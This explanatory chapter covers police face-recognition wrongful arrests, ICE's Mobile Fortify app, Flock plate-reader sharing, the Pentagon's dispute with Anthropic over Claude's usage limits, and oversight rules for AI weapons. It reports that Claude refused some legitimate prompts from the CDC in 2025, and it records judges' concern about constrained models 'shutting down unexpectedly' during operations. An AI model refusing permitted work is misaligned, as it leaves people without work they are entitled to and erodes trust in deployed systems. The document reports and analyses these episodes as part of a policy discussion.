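Police face recognition searches often return a list of the closest faces, from which an examiner chooses. If the culprit's photo isn't in the collection, every face on the list is wrong. A larger collection can then make a wrong match harder to spot, because it is more likely to include an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit.

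### Arrests on little more than a match

Police policies commonly describe a face recognition match as an investigative lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone rather than proof that they committed the crime. The Washington Post identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition and obtained records from 40 of them on cases that led to arrests. At 17 departments, the records lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

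The 15 departments were in 12 states, so the practice was not confined to a few careless forces. The two-thirds figure is a share of departments, so it doesn't show how many arrests lacked other evidence.

Robert Williams was the first person publicly reported to have been wrongfully arrested because of a face recognition match. After someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit, Michigan's state police ran a still of the thief from the surveillance video through face recognition software. The software returned hundreds of possible matches, and a trained examiner picked Williams. "I loved his facial hair growth pattern", she said in a later deposition. The matching photo came from his driver's licence (White 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young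 daughters, and held him for thirty hours (Open Casebook, *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*).

A person reviewed the software's output in this case, but she did so by comparing faces, as the software had already done. Line-ups have the same problem. If a program has searched 250,000 faces for the one most like the culprit's, a witness who remembers the culprit well may pick that face too, even if it belongs to someone else. The witness's choice is then weak evidence that the match is correct, much as agreement between Patriot posts was weak evidence of a missile. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an article by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted in this way.

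In St. Louis, police also used the software on unsuitable images. The user manual says the software needs a high-quality photo to return accurate candidates. Detectives investigating an assault on a train platform submitted a blurry still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The program returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. The victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, first pointed to a different man in the line-up, then chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him to imagine the men in a stocking cap. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In court, the lead detective denied that this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

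A face match can also seem more reliable as people pass it on. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator looking into fraud in Maryland sent a suspect's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but did not say who had run the search. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Williams spent six months in jail, though she had never been to Maryland.

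The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches, and Yu and Wessler later listed 14. Neither count can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since only seven states explicitly require by law that use of the technology be disclosed.

### Is the software or the police work at fault?

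*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, argues that the police, rather than the software, usually make the mistake. Some of the cases support this. In Miami, police correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's surveillance video, but the bank had sent the wrong clip, and he was a customer cashing a legitimate cheque. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Checking an alibi or a tattoo would probably have cleared most of the people in the Post's eight cases.

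The argument is right about the arrests but understates the problems with the software. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that the software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photos, but that nobody has independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor images and a person choosing from a list. Police therefore do not know how much weight to give a match in their own cases.

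Federal tests in 2019 found that some face recognition programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they did white men. The most accurate programs now show very small differences between demographic groups in government tests, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. A police department benefits from this improvement only if it buys one of those programs and uses suitable photos.

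Automation bias probably contributed to some arrests, but officers also wanted to solve their cases. The judge in Gatlin's case thought the detective was "over zealous". Unlike the Dutch benefit reviewers, who did not know why the model had picked a file, these officers could see both photographs. The resemblance may have made the match more persuasive than an unexplained score.

### What Detroit agreed to change

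Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024 and accepted new rules, without admitting liability. The ACLU had alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). The police department later adopted one, according to its statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*. Even so, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a face-recognition search in February 2023.

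*Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out the settlement's terms, which are much more specific than the usual instruction to treat a match as a lead. Officers may not request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up identification, and they need a reason independent of the match to hold the line-up. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. The accompanying report must disclose anything about the image that might make the result less reliable, and must warn that every result is false if the suspect's photo isn't in the database.

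The rules also restrict face recognition to still images and to investigations of certain violent crimes or first-degree home invasion, so a search for a watch thief would no longer qualify. Officers may not use it on mobile devices or to assess anyone's immigration status, and the penalty for misuse is dismissal.

Two terms make these rules harder to ignore than an ordinary policy. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken the protections before then. The department also had to audit its earlier cases, using a log of search requests that starts in February 2017. For each arrest or warrant up to August 2023 that followed a match, auditors had to look for independent evidence and tell prosecutors if there was none. Arrest reports often leave out the search, so the department could not have reliably found those cases without the log. Yu and Wessler report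 that Indiana has put a similar rule on warrants into state law.

### Mobile Fortify: a border system on the street

In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app returns biographical details and any order to remove the person from the country, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app and also uses it.

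The app first sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If that finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises the February 2025 privacy document that describes these steps.

Congress had authorised a biometric system to record foreigners entering and leaving the country, which led to the Traveler Verification Service. The service went through years of pilots, rulemaking and privacy review. CBP limited how long it kept data and let US citizens opt out if documents could establish their identity. Mobile Fortify uses the same matching technology without those protections. ICE does not let people decline, and the government keeps every photo for 15 years, including photos of citizens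 and those that match nobody.

Good results at a departure gate are poor evidence that the app will work on the street. Airline passengers have told the airline who they are, carry documents and should be in the collection of photos being searched. On the street, an officer may have no name to check, and the person may not be in the collection, in which case any match is false. The search may also cover hundreds of millions of photos instead of hundreds.

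### What officials treat a match as proving

ICE officials reportedly give a face-recognition match far more weight than CBP does. *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes a second-hand account of a briefing in which ICE officials said that a match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. By contrast, the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC and its allies, says that CBP and the agency that screens airline passengers check identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

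The face-recognition app has made mistakes, including misidentifying one woman twice, according to 404 Media. It is unclear how often this happens. The state of Illinois and the city of Chicago allege that the government had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026. Even if 99% of 100,000 scans were correct, about 1,000 would be wrong. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told 404 Media that ICE might not care about mistakes because a match gives officers a formal reason to detain someone. If so, ICE would have little incentive to raise the app's threshold for declaring a match.

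Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that Illinois and Chicago also describe officers using the app on citizens. Jesus Gutierrez told agents that he was a citizen but had no identification with him. They allegedly handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked vehicle and scanned his face, then released him when the app confirmed his citizenship. The scan may have shortened his detention, but he should not have needed one to go free unless the agents had a lawful reason to hold him.

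### Reviews before and after the launch

The February 2025 document was a Privacy Threshold Analysis, a short form the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy review. It describes what the app does, but that doesn't show how often street scans go wrong. A department-wide directive from 2023 had required bias testing and oversight by privacy and civil-rights offices. Illinois and Chicago say DHS rescinded it on or before 14 February 2025, months before the app's reported launch. The magazine WIRED found that DHS had also dismantled its centralised privacy reviews before the app was approved. Federal rules on high-impact AI are a separate check.

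Secrecy made outside review harder. When asked about the app in October 2025, DHS said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Much of what the public knows comes from leaks, lawsuits and records requests. We would expect this kind of late disclosure from outside if opacity had helped the expansion, but officials inside DHS knew what the app was for. They deliberately built it for use on people whom officers encounter, so it is a weaker example of function creep than the Dutch tax authority's blacklist.

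Courts have not settled whether the scanning is lawful. Illinois and Chicago argued that Congress allowed the collection of biometric data inside the country only after removal proceedings had begun. The government asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction and failure to state a valid claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had filed too late and had not established standing, the right to bring the case. They have until 1 February to refile, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

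Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that testimony and court findings suggest officers in Oregon used a map-based app to choose areas and a face-recognition tool to help make arrests in those areas. Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) covers a lawsuit by three people who had observed immigration operations. They allege that DHS illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted-traveller programmes. If they are right, a record made at a protest affected how the government treated them at the border.

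Nine Democratic senators wrote to ICE in September 2025 asking it to stop using the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify. The letter could not compel ICE to stop, and the agency kept using it. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that the app was integral to a 2026 operation in Minnesota, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

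### Extending the app to local police

DHS has also started giving the technology to local police who help enforce immigration law. In November 2025, 404 Media reported on a CBP app called Mobile Identify, which displayed an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. According to Just Futures Law (2026), the app gave officers no detailed information and had disappeared from Google's app store by February 2026. Without that information, officers had little basis for questioning the instruction.

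An internal DHS document obtained by Cox describes plans for another version of the app that more than a thousand local agencies could use. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some police already had access by June 2026. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU called the DHS document "embarrassingly cursory" and objected that local officers would be making immigration decisions they had not been trained to make. Detroit's rules would forbid its officers to use such an app on two grounds, but most of the country has no settlement like Detroit's.

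### The case for using face recognition

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal investigators used it to find suspects, then gathered phone-location data and social media posts. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. This is good evidence that face recognition is useful for finding leads, because the investigators also collected the kind of evidence that was missing in Gatlin's case.

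Immigration officers have lawful authority to find and arrest people who are in the country illegally, and they often have to establish who someone is. ICE told its staff to use the app for this. A quick, correct identification can end a stop sooner or let officers know that the person is wanted for a violent crime, but a mistake could make the stop more dangerous by leading officers to expect violence from someone harmless.

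Better software strengthens the agencies' case, but its benefits depend on how they use it. If an algorithm becomes one-tenth as likely to confuse two people and the agency searches ten times as many photos, each search still produces the same number of false matches. More accurate software also doesn't justify treating a match as stronger evidence than a birth certificate. The agencies could keep most of the benefit of quick leads while requiring officers to check documents and other evidence before detaining anyone.

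### Flock's shared number-plate network

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and software that reads their number plates. Towns and police departments typically buy them to solve local crimes such as car theft. Customers can let other police forces search their camera data, so an officer may be able to trace a car across several states. The cameras work the same way if that officer is looking for someone to deport, and the town that bought them may not notice the new purpose.

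Flock's number-plate reader system records which agency made each search and the reason the officer typed in. In May 2025, 404 Media reported on a search log that police in Danville, Illinois, had released under a public-records request. It contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police around the country had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. ICE did not need its own contract with Flock if it could ask a local officer to search.

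Illinois law prohibits sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. Flock responded by blocking searches of Illinois cameras if the stated reason included words such as "immigration", but an officer could avoid the block by typing "investigation" instead. The filter also did not prevent federal agencies from accessing the data directly. In August 2025, the Illinois secretary of state announced that an audit had found that CBP could search the state's plate data, and Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.

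Sania and colleagues studied six systems, including Flock, and found that fragmented systems can escape oversight because they spread accountability among many parties. A plate search may involve the town that owns the camera, the company that runs the network, the officer who searches and the federal agency that asked for the result. Each can say that another was responsible for checking the purpose of the search.

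Logs are one of the few ways to detect this kind of misuse, since a search leaves no trace on the camera or the car. They worked in Illinois because the entries were detailed enough to interpret and outsiders could obtain them. But the reason recorded in a log is only what the officer chose to give, and reviewers can see the search only after the officer has the results. Towns could catch more misuse by comparing a sample of entries with case files, and could prevent some of it by limiting which agencies can search.

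ICE would still have plate data if a town closed its own network to immigration searches. Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) reported in November that ICE officers were scanning plates at random despite DHS's privacy limits, while the agency moved to extend a contract for nationwide plate data.

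## Suppliers' limits on military use and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Flock could block searches of Illinois cameras because every search went through its own system. An AI company whose model runs on a military network may not be able to see what its customer is doing, so it has to rely mostly on a contract to limit use. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had such a contract with the Pentagon. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. The Pentagon then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and the two sides are still in court.

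### What a supplier can see and do

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a supplier's model. Anthropic's policy rules out certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a restriction is about as close as the supplier of a general-purpose model comes to stating an intended purpose.

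Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. The court order describes how much control Anthropic has over Claude Gov, and the government offered no evidence against that description.

| Means of control | Ordinary commercial use | Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customers agree to it | Pentagon's partners agree to a looser one, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |
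| Model behaviour | Training leads Claude to refuse some requests | Training still shapes the model, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it |
| Monitoring and logs | Safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic sees neither prompts nor scores |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic can stop supplying new versions but cannot shut down one it has delivered |

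Anthropic would not learn from any of these that the Pentagon had broken the terms. The risk scores might reveal a breach, but only to the customer, unlike Danville's log of plate searches, which outsiders could read.

Training is the only one of these limits that works at the moment of use, but it is crude because the model has only the information it is given. A model asked to summarise 500 phone calls may lack information about whether the callers are American or what an officer will do with the summary. Training can also lead a model to refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but the Pentagon later cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

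The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argues that a company's "red lines" work mainly as signals unless backed by enforceable technical and contractual safeguards. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, expects contract terms to fail and thinks only limits built into the model would reliably deter misuse, though they would be bad for business. Both are right that Anthropic could not police its terms. But the Pentagon is unlikely to have fought so hard over two clauses if it had felt free to ignore them. A written limit can restrain officials and their lawyers even if the supplier would never learn of a breach.

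### From trusted supplier to supply-chain risk

Claude reached classified networks through a partnership Palantir announced in November 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had meanwhile loosened its terms for defence customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", and the Pentagon had worked under both prohibitions without calling them a security risk.

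In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, as part of the department's new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all its AI contracts, requiring them to include "any lawful use" language.

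By then a second dispute had begun, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its technology in the operation.

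The record doesn't show whether the Anthropic executive was asking about legality, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic couldn't see how its model was being used, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways to find out. The Pentagon treated the question as a warning sign, which is a problem for any supplier in the same position.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, these threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

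Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new draft contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

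American forces were still using Claude with Maven when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order. The order allowed this during the phase-out. But the Pentagon was relying on Claude in combat, and two days later it said Anthropic might disable the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

The war also helped the government in court. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

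### Who should set the limits?

The government argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, wrote that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Amodei, and a company's principles can change with its owners or finances. If ten suppliers each had their own exceptions, a commander might have to remember ten sets of rules.

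Michael also said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. If so, an officer facing an urgent decision might have had to wait for the company's permission. That would come close to giving Anthropic a veto over an operation, although the call could only have loosened a limit already in the contract.

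The first part of Anthropic's two-part reply concerned surveillance. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that agencies could combine datasets, including data they buy, and infer people's networks or intentions even if they obtained every dataset legally.

Labour used to limit how many people a government could watch. Suppose an agency has lawful access to files on 330 million people and employs 1,000 analysts who can each read 20 files a day. They would need about 45 years to read them all. If 10,000 copies of a model each read one file a minute, they would finish in 23 days. Surveillance of everyone could then become routine without any change in the law on obtaining the files.

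Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", but the reliability argument does not depend on this ethical objection.

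"Any lawful use" does not answer that argument because a use can be lawful even if the model does it poorly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement but relied on an incorrect label. The phrase also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. If the customer's own lawyers decide, an unlawful use can last for years, as Robodebt did.

The government's argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against a limit the customer knows in advance, because a customer who dislikes the limit can buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and nobody in the litigation disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Switching would have kept decisions about war with elected officials without treating Anthropic as a threat.

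### What the courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the resulting cases went to different courts. The California case concerned a 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system. The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

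On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the 2010 law. She read that law as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She overturned the designation made under that law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

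The evidence for the designation was thin. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time, although the department's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

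On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. Under that reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. The majority also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

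Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, which includes "sabotage", as covering only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The courts disagreed less about the technology than the outcomes suggest. Neither ruling depended on Anthropic being able to access or alter a model it had already delivered. The appeals court was concerned about new versions, which the Pentagon needs because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it and decides when to install it.

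Testing might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, because testers give the model prompts that resemble real work. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that is true of every supplier's model. By the majority's reasoning, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it openly insisted on limits. This gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about how they train their models, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about the software it buys.

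The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin attributed the government's actions to the company's public statements, because the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. Both explanations are partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defence, an order that the government conceded had no basis in statute.

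On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to reconsider the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Claude is excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies.

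### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "have never raised" its concerns, but within days, Irion writes, OpenAI was "scrambling to clarify" that its contract would include safeguards, particularly on surveillance of US citizens.

Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in the OpenAI deal was "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but any such safeguard can be judged by whether it prohibits something the law permits. The January strategy requires AI contracts to allow any lawful use, so a promise not to break surveillance law would add no restriction on the Pentagon. Anthropic's two prohibitions covered uses that the law permits, which is why the Pentagon objected to them.

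Even Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only Americans. Irion notes that US law authorises the interception of foreigners' communications abroad, so "any lawful use" would permit a great deal of surveillance of non-Americans. Anthropic's terms for defence customers also expressly allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence.

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had made after the Project Maven controversy. It could do so without anyone else's agreement because the pledge was company policy, not a term in a customer's contract. Anthropic's prohibitions were harder to remove because they were in a contract and the company was willing to lose the business over them. Even so, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations.

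The court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities. If their employers had taken the same position, the Pentagon would have had fewer other suppliers to turn to. When suppliers compete for the work, one company's refusal mostly determines whose model the Pentagon uses rather than what it uses the model for.

### Dependence on both sides

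The Pentagon found it hard to remove Claude quickly. Its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to do so, and contractors had to identify where they had used the model. Some had built it into their products, while others had used it to create products that no longer contained it. Trade associations told the court that the order had caused a "compliance crisis" for companies that had used Claude in work they sold to the government.

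Narrower measures, such as removing Claude only from systems where a refusal could endanger an operation, might have been less disruptive. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by the Pentagon's main contractors. The court was judging how much the law required him to do, but its decision also suggests that the Pentagon had no ready list of where it depended on the model. Without one, it would struggle to enforce a limit on use.

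The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. Court filings cite news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Lin saw this as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Officials may instead have considered the model useful enough to accept some risk, but that would weaken the case for excluding Anthropic completely.

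Anthropic also depended on the Pentagon for revenue. It told the court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A company facing losses on that scale has good reason to compromise, and few companies could afford not to.

Anthropic's power to restrict Claude had shrunk as the military came to rely on the model. The company could not see users' prompts or switch off a model it had delivered, and many users reached Claude through Palantir. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, but the Pentagon could keep using the old one for as long as it wanted.

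A supplier has the most leverage before a customer builds operations around its model. It could then require, as a condition of sale, that independent inspectors with the right clearances have access to the logs and check them on its behalf. Anthropic's prohibitions came without such an arrangement, so even if the Pentagon had accepted them again in February, the company would still have had to take the Pentagon's word that it was complying.

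## Rules and audits that tie an AI system to a stated purpose

Anthropic could not check how the Pentagon used Claude, but governments can limit and inspect their own systems. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a White House memorandum for US civil agencies and the European Union's AI Act all try to do this. Four questions help compare them: who states what a system is for, what kind of change requires a new review, who checks, and who may waive the rules.

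| | Directive 3000.09 | Memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI in US federal agencies | AI sold or used in the EU |
| Who states the purpose | The service or command that wants the weapon | The agency, in an impact assessment | The provider, usually the company that sells the system |
| Change that requires a new review | Substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures | A change that makes earlier evaluations misleading | A new purpose that makes a system high-risk, or a substantial modification of a high-risk system |
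| Who checks | Three senior Pentagon officials, twice | A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system | Usually the provider, with national authorities supervising |
| Who may waive | The deputy defense secretary | The agency's chief AI officer | A national authority, for a limited time |
| Main exclusion | Systems that are not weapons | National security systems | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

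### When a changed weapon needs a new review

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the rules for autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human input. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before troops can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. By then, the officials should have evidence of realistic testing and a plan for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

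Reviewers approve a weapon only for a stated scope. Suppose they approve a drone that hunts enemy radars in open desert, and the Army later wants a version that hunts vehicles in towns. The new version would need both approvals again, even with nearly identical software, because its surroundings and targets would be substantially different. Commanders must also use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval, so the limits apply in the field as well as during purchasing.

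This definition of scope is nearly complete, but its list of changes leaves out scale and pace. An army could expand from 50 approved drones to 5,000 without changing anything on the list, even though a rare error would then happen a hundred times as often. The service that wants a change also has to recognise that it is substantial and submit it for review.

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior approval, including those that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against fast or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and can intervene. This exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode. It makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but Patriots were in this kind of defensive role when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive addresses that problem elsewhere by requiring the weapon's owner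 to watch for changes in operating conditions that call for more testing.

Few weapons, if any, seem to have gone through the senior review. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. Breaking Defense (2023) found it unclear whether that had changed, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. The United States may have built few weapons outside the exemptions, or project managers may have avoided features that would require approval. Either way, there is little public evidence of how strict the review is in practice.

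The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch considers a significant loophole. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish a waiver. It also sets no time limit on one, so a weapon that enters service this way could stay in service after the emergency has passed.

### Why most decision-support software falls outside

The directive applies only to weapons. Maven can find a target and recommend an aircraft to strike it, but it carries no explosives, so the Pentagon can treat it as outside the directive.

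Even if the Pentagon counted Maven as part of a weapon, it would probably classify that weapon as "semi-autonomous", a category for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and determine when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing and legal review, but not senior approval.

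The category depends on whether a person selects the target, and the directive has no measure of how carefully they do it. An officer who accepts a suggestion every two seconds and one who studies each suggestion for an hour both count as selecting targets. Software first used to give advice could therefore come to make almost every decision in practice without changing category. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify which levels are appropriate.

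One reasonable argument for leaving decision-support software out of the Pentagon's directive is that a person can still reject its advice. Another is that a rule covering every map or spreadsheet behind a strike would be unworkable, though the Pentagon could distinguish a map from software that proposes particular people or buildings as targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

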